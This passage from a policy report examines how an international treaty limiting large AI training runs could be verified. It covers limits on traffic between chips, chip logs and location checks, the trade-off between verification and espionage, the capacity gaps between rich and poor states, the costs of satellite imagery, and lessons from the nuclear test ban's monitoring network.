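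Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers, but not for the group to join a large training run. If the group produced 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, it would need to send 0.4 megabytes a second. A single update to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at that speed would take nearly six days, and training requires many thousands of updates.

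Such a limit would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and the verifier would not need to see any code. That makes it the most practical of these proposals for the near future, provided inspectors can visit the site and monitor the cables. It would not suit data centres whose lawful work includes training, and the margin will shrink as developers learn to train models with less communication between sites.

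### Logs and locations from the chips

A chip could also log its own work and sign the log. This could provide the most precise evidence, because the chip handles the code, the data and the model directly. The chip would need a start-up process that allows only approved control software, and a private key that the chip's owner cannot extract. Versions of these features are already common in AI chips. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, protects a customer's program and data from the company that owns the machine.

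Those products protect customers in ordinary business, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government. Baker and colleagues say the remaining work includes publishing security designs openly, finding a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and getting leading manufacturers to adopt those designs. Insecure chips might need replacing, so even a successful design would take years to spread through the world's data centres.

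A faster option is to attach a separate security processor to each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips it may communicate with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in less than two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of their study still describes secure chips and trusted computers as targets for research.

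Location checks are closer to use because they require much less of the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the location to a region or country, though not usually to a building. This would help a verifier notice that declared chips had moved abroad, but would not show what they were computing.

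Commercial and political interest in location checks comes mainly from American export controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would have required location checks on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. A check that catches smugglers may still be too weak for a treaty. MIRI notes that current chips are not built to protect their private keys against a well-resourced attacker, and without that protection a chip's location could be faked. Each state would also have to consider who designs the chips and runs the servers.

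All these devices would work better together. A meter gives a total that the logs must match, and a location check can confirm that the logs cover all the declared chips. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both the built-in and the external devices until there is substantial progress on the missing parts. An agreement signed in 2026 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, meters, seals and cameras, perhaps with limits on the connections between chips.

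### How proof of compliance can expose secrets

Better instruments could make an agreement harder to accept. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that each side must see enough to know that the other is complying, but not so much that it could exploit the other's weaknesses in a war. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, the two cannot reach a deal, even when both would prefer the limits to an arms race.

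The problem is worst when lawful and forbidden work take place in the same building. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI and cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian industry, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large AI data centre is conspicuous, like a silo, but has many uses, like a fermenter.

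Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them, without any limit on AI development. To confirm that a run was as declared, a monitor might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how quickly the monitored state could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. Even simple reports that chips were available or out of order could, over time, show how reliable a country's computing was. A state must also consider what a rival might extract from stored data years later with better AI.

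These concerns can reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification. This requires more access, which increases the first state's fear of espionage. Daley therefore thinks a technically stronger monitor could make agreement less likely.

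This is a plausible mechanism, but Daley has no measurements to show how strong it is. States can also come to accept more intrusive inspection. Moscow refused more than three inspections a year in 1963 but admitted resident American inspectors in 1988. Politics had changed by then, however, and the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for one kind of object of known size. Verifiers of AI training have nothing so simple to look for. Daley also accepts that if a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading state would have little reason to join even a perfectly discreet scheme.

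### Devices that answer only yes or no

One response is to build devices that release only a verdict, like the secure computers proposed for checking declarations of use. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability". The proof of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the host must be able to check what the device collected, kept and disclosed. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Harack and colleagues propose a broader arrangement, with specialised devices in data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could check the evidence without exposing it.

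A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a series of them can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. If it may ask whether a run used more than half the permitted computation, then more than a quarter or three-quarters, and so on, ten answers would determine the total to within a thousandth of the limit. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions and how often the verifier may ask them. Even then, the timing of the answers might reveal when a laboratory starts its runs. Daley mentions recent experiments that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but they did not test a whole treaty system against a hostile state.

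The bigger difficulty is trust in the device. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from weapons and, through an "information barrier", show inspectors only whether it met agreed criteria. The host had to be sure that the instrument revealed nothing else, and the inspectors that the host had not rigged the result. The project produced prototypes, but no treaty has used them.

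Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about AI because cryptography already supports verification across the internet. But internet security mostly protects two parties from outsiders when both want to communicate. Under a treaty, the state that physically controls the device may be trying to deceive the verifier. Cryptography can still help, but only if both sides can inspect the hardware and trust it afterwards.

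A "no" could result from a violation, a broken sensor or a lawful job that the device had misread, and the verifier could not tell which from the answer alone. An innocent state might have to disclose the information that the device was protecting to clear its name. The treaty would need a fast, agreed procedure for resolving such cases, such as a visit by inspectors with limited access. Daley points out that the verifier gets no warning if it discovers a violation only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

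Daley proposes that government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists test the devices before negotiators settle their positions, to find out what each can detect, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. An international group of seismologists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, spending two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. AI is developing too fast for a timetable that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, which rival countries could begin separately.

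## The capacity gap between states

States differ greatly in their ability to use satellites, declarations and instruments. This capacity gap has several parts, because a state that wanted to play a full role in verification would have to be able to:

- sense, which means collecting evidence with its own satellites or instruments;
- obtain data that others have collected, such as commercial images, sales records or an inspectorate's findings;
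- analyse the data and judge how far to trust them;
- report on its own sites and chips as the treaty requires;
- act on a finding, for example by demanding an inspection or imposing a penalty.

A state may have some of the abilities needed for verification and lack others. A government that buys a satellite image still needs analysts who can tell a chiller from a cooling tower, and allies who will support it if it accuses another state. The private analysts who found China's missile silos in 2021 could obtain and analyse images, but they had no official standing to act on them. In 1993, the IAEA had excellent laboratories but no satellites, and it could not make North Korea admit its inspectors.

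### Who owns the satellites

The United States and China have the largest fleets of imaging satellites. They also build roughly three-quarters of the world's Earth observation satellites, according to Space Insider's *Earth Observation Market Map*. China launched more than 120 remote-sensing satellites in 2025 and now has over 640 in orbit, second only to the United States, according to The Economist (2026). The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* counts more than 510 that can help the Chinese military with surveillance and reconnaissance, perhaps because it uses a narrower definition. State and private ownership are hard to separate. Jilin-1, China's largest constellation, has over a hundred satellites and belongs to a company with close ties to the army. The company plans to be able to photograph any place on Earth every ten minutes.

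Access to space is less equal than the number of countries with satellites suggests. By the end of 2025, 109 countries had put at least one satellite into orbit, according to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026), but only 12 countries can launch one themselves. Many newcomers, such as Uganda and Zimbabwe, began with small satellites from university projects or training programmes, which are unlikely to produce images sharp enough to identify a substation. US organisations operate 76% of all active satellites, but this share overstates American dominance because most of those satellites provide broadband and cannot take photographs.

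Rich states lack some sensing equipment too. *Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023), a study for the space-policy organisation Secure World Foundation, examined what states would need to verify limits on anti-satellite weapons. Judging from unclassified sources, it concluded that no state or group of states had enough equipment and expertise for comprehensive verification. It found that only the United States could detect missile launches worldwide, and that nobody had a complete picture of the objects in orbit. The finding on equipment applies only partly to AI, since data centres stay in one place and commercial satellites already photograph them. The shortage of expertise is more relevant, because few people have experience inferring a data centre's contents from its outdoor equipment.

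Silverstein also argues that, because states verify agreements when trust is low, each party must be able to do its part without outside help. This rule fits Washington and Moscow well but is too strict for a treaty with many members. Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot check their neighbours' reactors and rely on the IAEA to do so.

### Analysts, chips and salaries

Almost anyone can now obtain satellite images. Customers can direct some commercial satellites from home for a fee, and a commercial sensor with a resolution of 10 centimetres went into orbit in March 2025, according to the OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026). But the OECD's review of the space economy found that buyers often need tailored analysis and other data to check the images against. For data centres, the other data include permits, cooling specifications and records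 of chip purchases. Epoch AI uses all of these and has still misidentified cooling equipment.

A verifier needs its own chips to analyse what another state's chips have been computing. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips and China 15%. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models, so the other 160 or so could not re-run a sample of another state's declared jobs at home.

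AI assurance, the subject of the brief, means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. It differs from treaty verification because the developer is rarely trying to deceive a foreign government. But both need many of the same skills, and the 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America whom Dias interviewed described shortages that would also affect a treaty. Many considered the lack of computing power a major obstacle. One well-known set of tests from Stanford University took about 19,500 chip-hours to run on openly available models. A verifier that re-ran 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 730,000 chip-hours a month, 37 times as many.

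Staff may be even harder to obtain. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Private companies compete less for nuclear and chemical specialists than for AI engineers. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years of service, so it regularly loses people it has trained.

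The pay gap matters most for work that only AI specialists can do, such as judging whether a log describes a real training run. Technicians on ordinary salaries can count chips or read meters, but poor states are short of technicians too, and their budgets are small. Dias reports initial allocations for AI trust and safety of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $82 million for the US AI safety institute in 2025 and $65 million for the British one. India's allocation would pay four engineers for a year at the bottom of the frontier pay range. Indian salaries are lower, but lower pay encourages skilled people to move abroad, which worsens the shortage.

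### Inability and unwillingness to report

Even a state with no interest in monitoring others needs officials and records to meet its own reporting duties. The annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention require neither satellites nor inspectors, yet the 2025 figures cited earlier show reports from only 113 of nearly 190 members. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list low participation, a lack of analysis, and doubts about accuracy and completeness among the system's weaknesses.

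The total doesn't show why some 75 members failed to report. They may have lacked staff, had little to report or preferred to keep quiet. The motives of the 74 states that reported but restricted access to their reports are clearer, because these states were able to report and chose secrecy.

Chemical declarations are also an imperfect measure of capacity. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention with no relevant plants or trade owes no annual industry declaration, so a state that files none may be acting lawfully. To measure compliance, an analyst would have to compare the declarations received with those due.

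The Paris Agreement on climate change makes allowances for states that cannot meet its full reporting rules. Least developed countries and small island states may submit their progress reports at their own discretion. Other developing countries may follow looser rules where they lack capacity, but must state which rules they have relaxed, what capacity they lack and when they expect to improve. An AI treaty could require similar explanations. If a state said it had no chip register because it had no trained staff, the treaty body could offer to train some. Refusing the offer would suggest that the state was unwilling to keep a register, although it might also refuse for fear of letting foreigners near its records.

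### The cost of an accusation

A state may hesitate to act even when it has good evidence. Dias points out that the European Union's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies, provoked threats of tariffs and other trade measures. Most developing countries could not withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. Dias was writing about domestic regulation, but formally accusing a great power of breaking a treaty would probably provoke at least as strong a reaction.

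Challenge inspections have the same problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request them when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help a small state that has evidence but fears retaliation, though not one that lacks evidence.

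### Four types of developing country

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that developing countries are too varied to treat as one group. They assess each country's infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and combine this with what its government wants from AI governance. They identify four main types:

| Type | Examples | Capability and aims |
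|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | Low to medium capability; wants AI to improve farming, health and education |
| Rule-balancing | Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam | Medium capability; prefers flexible regional guidelines |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | Medium to high capability; builds its own computing infrastructure and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Weak capability; adopts rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies |

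Cai and Guan's typology is useful for showing that averages can mislead, but it is a poor guide to which states could verify a treaty. Uruguay ranks 55th on the index of government AI readiness they use, yet they place it in the group with the weakest capability. Mexico ranks 77th, behind Kenya at 68th, but is in the group with the strongest. These mismatches can arise because the types also reflect what governments want. The index itself measures readiness for AI in general, not whether a state could trace chips through customs.

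The number of data centres in a country is an imperfect guide to its AI capacity, because many data centres are small or contain no AI chips. The United States has more than 4,400, Germany about 500, China 369 and all of Africa about 260. Germany is ahead of China by this measure, although Dias puts 15% of the world's AI chip clusters in China.

Cai and Guan believe that most developing countries mainly lack the ability to govern AI, not the will. Their indicators support the claim about ability better than the claim about will. Dias finds that political will is also weak where governments face hunger or ethnic violence, or fear that checks on AI will slow its adoption. A lack of resources may explain the apparent unwillingness in such places, and a treaty body would find it hard to tell the two apart.

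### A small state searching for small clusters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give every member 120 days to find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. In that time, each member would also submit a register listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

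Rwanda has three data centres, and officials could visit all of them in a week. Finding every covered cluster would be harder, because three standard servers with eight H100s each would count as one if they were in the same building, and a university, hospital or film studio might own that many.

Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100 or 16. For a government searching its own territory for the smallest clusters, the tools they rate very useful are compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over or store their chips, surveillance of the black market, and sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers. A state searching for these clusters therefore needs customs officers, detectives and technicians far more than satellite or aerial images.

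One advantage for a small state is that few AI chips have entered the country. If the total is 400 H100-equivalents, foreign suppliers' sales records may identify most of the buyers. But the records must be very accurate, because a 5% error would be 20 chips, enough for an illegal cluster.

The deadline is also unrealistic by the draft's own standards. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues allow two years for registering the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, compared with the 120 days in the treaty text. Even a well-organised state might miss the deadline, and one with few trained officials almost certainly would. The treaty would need to treat a late or incomplete register differently from a deliberately false one, or it would put many honest states in breach within months.

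### A state that cannot look inside a foreign-owned data centre

According to Cai and Guan, Microsoft has expanded its cloud services in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, and Huawei and Alibaba supply computing infrastructure across South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa. A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre controls the land, the grid connection and the police. It can meter the building's electricity and compare the declared number of chips with customs records. But the company and its customers hold the logs, code and models that would show what the chips are doing, and may keep them in another country.

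Foreign law can make this evidence harder to obtain. Dias points to the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which stops American companies from giving foreign authorities personal communications or files stored in the cloud, even in anonymised form. The exceptions require a legal assistance treaty or an agreement under the US CLOUD Act. Power readings and chip counts contain no personal communications, so the host could probably still obtain them. The restriction would matter more for training data and detailed logs, which a verifier may need to tell a forbidden training run from lawful work. An AI treaty could create a legal route, but only if the company's home country agreed.

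Baker and colleagues suggest making host governments responsible for reporting violations. This would work well against a government that could inspect a company's facilities and chose not to. But a government without that ability would have to sign a declaration the company had written, and would share the blame if it were false.

Money alone does not close the capacity gap. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th on the readiness index and can easily afford satellite images, but Cai and Guan still describe it as moving from dependence on outsiders to becoming a regional hub. A host state has the most influence before a data centre opens, when it can refuse a grid connection until the company accepts meters and inspectors. But it may be afraid to do so if a neighbouring country would offer easier terms.

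### A state with no AI industry that wants to check the great powers

A state without AI chips would have almost nothing to declare under an AI treaty. It might still care a great deal whether the United States and China were complying, since the dangers the treaty was meant to prevent could affect every country. With commercial satellite images and skilled analysts, it could estimate the power capacity of large sites but not learn what their chips were computing. It would probably have no informants inside the laboratories.

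The draft agreement would leave a state without its own technical means of verification dependent on others. The agreement's technical body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China to support their own verification. The executive council, which those two countries would found, would decide which other states, if any, to invite to its discussions and give sensitive information.

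Rivalry between the two powers would offer some reassurance, because each would have good reason to expose the other's cheating. It would not help if both were cheating, or if the one that discovered a violation preferred to keep quiet. Governments sometimes put other goals ahead of resolving doubts about compliance, as Fischer thinks Washington did with North Korea in 1994.

If the small state did find evidence of a violation, it would need someone to inspect the site. Under the draft, the executive council approves challenge inspections, and its members must agree unanimously to any new action. The United States or China could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. The small state could publish its evidence, as private analysts do, but this might only embarrass the violator and would not lead to an inspection. Silverstein notes that verification must detect violations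 early enough for the injured parties to seek recourse, but a state that can only publish its evidence may have none.

### Whether only a few states matter

There is a strong argument that the gap would be harmless under a short agreement that limits only the largest training runs. The United States and China have nine-tenths of the world's AI chip clusters, so a treaty that those two could verify might be enough, even if other states could not analyse satellite images. Few other countries could carry out such runs, and the two powers could watch those few themselves. The argument is weaker for stricter and longer agreements.

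The remaining tenth is still a lot of computing power. If that share applies to the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by late 2025, it comes to about 1.5 million. On the earlier assumptions, a thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. An American or Chinese developer could also rent chips in whichever country checked them least.

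Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Such shipments can pass through third countries, whose customs officers may have the best chance of stopping them. Reliable records of new chips also depend on places outside the United States and China. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

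The capacity gap could also weaken a treaty's legitimacy. Dias cites a 2024 UN survey which found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven important AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Leaving these countries out of a treaty would not in itself help anyone cheat, but the great powers would need their governments to share customs records, admit inspectors and enforce penalties. Governments are less likely to do so based on findings they cannot check. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

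The objection also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing limits elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. At the threefold annual improvement they cite, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. If the draft's restrictions on research failed to stop this trend, dangerous work would fit in clusters too small for satellites to help find. The great powers would then depend more on chip registers, customs checks and police work in other countries, including many that now lack the staff for them.

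## What lower-cost monitoring could give poorer states

A state without satellites can already get images of many large data centres cheaply or for free if it knows where they are. Searching for unknown sites can cost far more. Either way, it also needs people who can interpret the images and permission to show them to others.

### Free and paid images

The European Union and the United States publish images from their Sentinel and Landsat satellites for free. Google Earth offers much sharper images from companies such as Airbus, but only for the dates it has. To get a sharp image of a particular place and time, a government must usually order one. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the place, the resolution and the seller.

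Companies also sell subscriptions to coarser images that they collect routinely. Planet's *Tropical Forest Observatory*, for example, offers monthly images of the tropics from the American company's small satellites. Global Forest Watch's *Planet Imagery is No Longer Available on GFW* (2025) compares the free alternatives for people who monitor forests, and these show buildings at the same resolutions.

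| Source | Cost | Resolution | Age of images | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Free | 10 m | Days | Too coarse to identify equipment |
| Landsat 8 | Free | 30 m | Days | Shows only the largest buildings |
| Google's satellite images | Free to view | 15 m to 15 cm, depending on the place | Usually one to three years | User cannot choose the date |
| Planet's tropical forest images | $1,800 a year | Under 5 m | About a month | One user, for non-commercial forest work |
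| New commercial order | $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | 0.5 m or finer | Buyer requests a date | Price and cloud |

The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days, or six times a month. If cloud hides a site on 70% of passes, the chance of at least one clear image in a month is 88%. If cloud hides it on 90% of passes, the chance falls to 47%, and it is lower still if cloudy days come in long spells. A tropical state could then use free radar images from Sentinel-1. *Emerging Satellites for Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Verification* (Patton, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual resolution of these images as 5 by 20 metres. At that resolution, a building covers about as many pixels as it does in a Sentinel-2 image, enough to follow construction in outline.

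The federation's study of the Ajman data centre used only free images. Six were sharp images from Google Earth, taken between May 2024 and August 2025, and two were from Sentinel-2. The longest gap between the sharp images was six and a half months. The free images were enough to cast doubt on a company's claim about its progress, but a verifier who needed a sharp image from the previous week would have had to buy one.

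A licence can also limit what a state does with an image. Subscribers to Planet's forest service may publish screenshots with a credit but not the original images, and governments need a separate licence for operational use. In a treaty dispute, other members would want the original to rule out tampering. Patton and colleagues recommend that each image carry a digital signature, added on the satellite if possible, and that companies be able to retrace every later processing step. Sentinel images avoid part of this problem because anyone can download the same file from the public archive.

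### A budget for watching and searching

Suppose a government wants to watch 30 known data centres. It could compile the list from public databases such as Data Center Map and Baxtel, which draw on permits and news reports, although the Federation of American Scientists warns that their accuracy and completeness vary. If each site covers 10 square kilometres and images cost $25 per square kilometre, a year of monthly images costs $90,000:

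30 sites × 10 km² × 12 months × $25 = $90,000

The actual cost could be several times higher, because sellers often charge for a minimum area. The same programme would cost $225,000 with a minimum of 25 square kilometres per image ($625 per image), or $900,000 with a minimum of 100 square kilometres ($2,500 per image). These prices are consistent with the federation's estimate that a recent, sharp image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars.

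The government also has to pay analysts. If comparing an image with earlier ones and writing up the result takes half a day, 360 images take 180 working days, most of one person's year. A second analyst should check the work. At an illustrative $40,000 each, the two would cost $80,000, nearly as much as the images at the lowest price. At international inspectors' salaries, they would cost $160,000 to $260,000.

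A poor state could cut its image bill from $90,000 to $30,000 by ordering sharp images every three months and using Sentinel in between. It would still have six to ten sharp images over the 18 to 30 months of a typical project.

Searching for unknown sites would cost more than monitoring known ones. At $15 per square kilometre, one set of images covering 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, would cost $7.5 million, which is more than Brazil's initial allocation for AI trust and safety. If an analyst could examine 50 square kilometres an hour, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's time, and add $240,000. The state would also have to repeat the search, because construction could begin after the images were taken.

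At the same price, images of all of China would cost about $144 million. The CTBTO, which is preparing the nuclear test ban's verification system, had a budget of $139 million for all its work in 2025, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

A sensible searcher would buy sharp images only of areas near high-voltage lines, because large data centres usually need a strong grid connection. If the country in the example had 10,000 kilometres of these lines, a strip extending five kilometres on each side would cover at most 100,000 square kilometres, and images of it would cost $1.5 million. However, a developer with its own gas turbines could build outside the strip.

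Free Sentinel images could reduce the cost further. Analysts could compare images taken a year apart, mark every large new building, and buy sharper images only of those. If they marked 400 buildings and had to buy images covering 25 square kilometres around each, the images would cost $150,000, a fiftieth of the price of the full search. One analyst, spending half a day on each building, would need most of a year to check them all.

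This cheaper search would find large new buildings, but it could miss a data centre in an old one. xAI, for example, installed Colossus in a disused appliance factory. The new substations and turbines outside would have shown up in images, but they are hard to recognise at 10-metre resolution. Small clusters in offices or universities would show even fewer signs from above. Watching known sites is cheap and finding large new ones may be affordable, but a poor state could not rely on images to find small or converted sites.

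### What automatic image analysis could save

Software that examines images automatically would reduce labour costs, but not the price of the images. Analysts account for only 3% of the cost of the full search above, so replacing all of them would save little. Software would help more with the cheaper search, where the images are free at first and the main task is to compare thousands of them. It could also monitor the 30 known sites and alert an analyst when something changed.

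In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still considered automatic detection of data centres mostly conceptual. A specialised detector would need many labelled images to train on, and it would have to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, which is difficult even for people. The shortage of examples may matter less for general-purpose AI models, which can interpret kinds of images they weren't specifically trained on, though someone would still have to measure how often they were wrong.

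Measuring how often the software misses data centres also requires known examples. If it finds all 20 known data centres in a test, it could still miss as many as 14% of sites in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a country has only five data centres and the software finds them all, that upper limit rises to 45%. A small state would therefore need test images from abroad, but these might mislead it, because substations and other equipment look different from one country to another. A good score on American sites would also be little guide to how well the software would detect a site whose owner was trying to disguise it.

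The nuclear test ban offers a useful comparison. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that member states' technical experts approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA as the new starting point for analysing signals from the treaty's monitoring stations. The program combines signals from many stations to work out which events probably caused them, taking into account how likely such events were beforehand. Human analysts review its list of events before issuing the official bulletin. Member states can see both the program's list and the reviewed one, so their own experts can check what the analysts added or removed.

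The CTBTO had about 30 years of archived data when the experts approved the program. An AI treaty would begin with far fewer examples. Epoch AI's database, probably the best public collection, has only 99 sites. The treaty body could build a better collection by requiring members to declare their sites, then sharing images of those sites and of ordinary warehouses and factories. Poorer states could use this collection to test any software others offered them, though they would still need a few people who understood the results.

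### Norway's free images of tropical forests

A rich state or a treaty body could also buy images for everyone. Norway did this for tropical forests. In September 2020 its environment ministry awarded a contract to Kongsberg Satellite Services, which worked with Planet and Airbus. The contract was worth up to 405 million Norwegian kroner, then about $43.5 million (Planet 2020). The programme produced a new picture of the tropics every month, covering 45 million square kilometres with pixels smaller than five metres, according to a presentation published by the European Space Agency.

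Even if Norway spent the whole sum, more than four years of monthly images cost about $1 per square kilometre, or about two cents for each monthly view. The lowest price for a single commercial image is about 800 times as high. But if that image has half-metre pixels rather than five-metre ones, it has 100 times as many per square kilometre, so the price per pixel is only about eight times as high. In 2016, Patton and colleagues expected large fleets of small satellites to make images cheaper for treaty verification. They seem to have been right about coarse images bought in bulk. With five-metre pixels, analysts could follow the construction of a large data centre but not count its fans.

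Many people used the Norwegian images. Planet (2021) reported more than 9,000 registered users from 130 countries after the first year, and 70% of the users it surveyed said the images had become their main source. In 2023 Norway's environment minister, Espen Barth Eide, extended the programme and said that public access had led to more effective protection of rainforests, though he was judging a programme his own government had paid for. SpaceWatch.Global (2023) adds that users mostly viewed forests in a few countries, including Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Indonesia. These figures show demand for free images but not how much forest the programme saved.

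The contract ended on 23 January 2025. NICFI, the Norwegian climate and forest initiative that ran the programme, said that Planet and Kongsberg would temporarily keep some of the images available for free. On 1 April Global Forest Watch, a public website for monitoring forests, removed the latest images and the archive. Norway had planned a new phase for later that year, but a losing bidder successfully challenged the contract award in court. Norway then cancelled the procurement, as NICFI announced in *Norway cancels procurement for Tropical Forest Satellite Data Program* (2025).

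Planet's paid subscription now gives researchers, journalists and non-profits access to the archive and new monthly images, but it does not cover routine monitoring by governments.

Norway has since put money into SEPAL, a forest-monitoring platform run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). NICFI's *Norway and FAO scale up forest monitoring for climate action* (2026) reports that Norway promised 90 million kroner (which FAO values at $9.5 million) for a third phase. The plans include training, better AI tools and continued access to high-resolution images, including the original programme's archive. SEPAL had more than 30,000 active users in 205 countries and territories by June 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *Norway and FAO expand forest monitoring to boost climate action* (2026). It appears that no new tender has been issued to replace the original programme.

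The parties to an AI treaty could copy the purchase but would need a more durable contract. Losing an archive would be especially damaging, because analysts need old images to show that a building is new or that its cooling equipment has grown. The buyer should therefore obtain a permanent right to keep and share every image it has paid for, and should not depend on one donor or supplier.

Sharing would also make sharp images affordable. Suppose a treaty body bought monthly images of 500 declared sites, covering 25 square kilometres around each, at $25 per square kilometre. It would pay $3.75 million a year. Split among 100 members, that is $37,500 each, less than the cost of one analyst in the earlier example. If all 100 bought the images separately, they would spend $375 million. A company might charge more for a licence that let 100 governments use the same images, but only a hundredfold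 increase would remove the whole saving.

### The test ban's national data centres

Free data do not help a state that has nobody to use them. The organisation that runs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network has worked on this problem for decades. Every signatory may receive the network's data. To do so, a state opens a secure account and then names a national data centre, usually an existing scientific institution. Jamaica's is the earthquake unit at the University of the West Indies.

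In 2022, a quarter of a century after the treaty opened for signature, about 25% of signatories still lacked an account, a data centre or both, according to CTBTO (2023). The organisation then began a programme to bring in the rest. It offers training to all signatories and computer equipment especially to the least developed, landlocked and small island states (CTBTO, *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*). Users also get free software, "NDC in a box", for analysing the signals.

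The CTBTO reports that by the end of 2025, 17 states had set up or revived a data centre, 13 had opened or reactivated an account, and 19 had received equipment. The new centres that year were in Somalia and Latvia. Technicians also installed equipment in Yemen, Eswatini, the Solomon Islands and several other countries.

More states can obtain the data than make much use of them. In August 2025, the CTBTO counted about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states. Another 34 signatories had no access, and some states with access made only limited use of the data. The organisation is now studying how much the new centres use the data and interviewing their staff. Until it publishes the results, the number of new centres shows only that more states can take part.

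Training has to continue because people leave and equipment fails. CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 data-centre staff and station operators since 1999, over six times the current number of authorised users. The figures are not directly comparable, because many trainees operate stations rather than analyse data, but some of the difference is probably due to people changing jobs or retiring. Several states also had to revive accounts or data centres, which suggests that earlier efforts had lapsed.

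Upkeep is a particular problem at the network's secondary seismic stations, because the treaty makes the host country pay for their operation and maintenance. CTBTO says this is a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations do not belong to a larger, well-maintained network. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to pay. Two stations in Indonesia resumed operation in 2025, while stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka still needed more work. Giving poor states meters or computers under an AI treaty would bring the same costs, so the treaty should include funding for repairs and replacements from the start.

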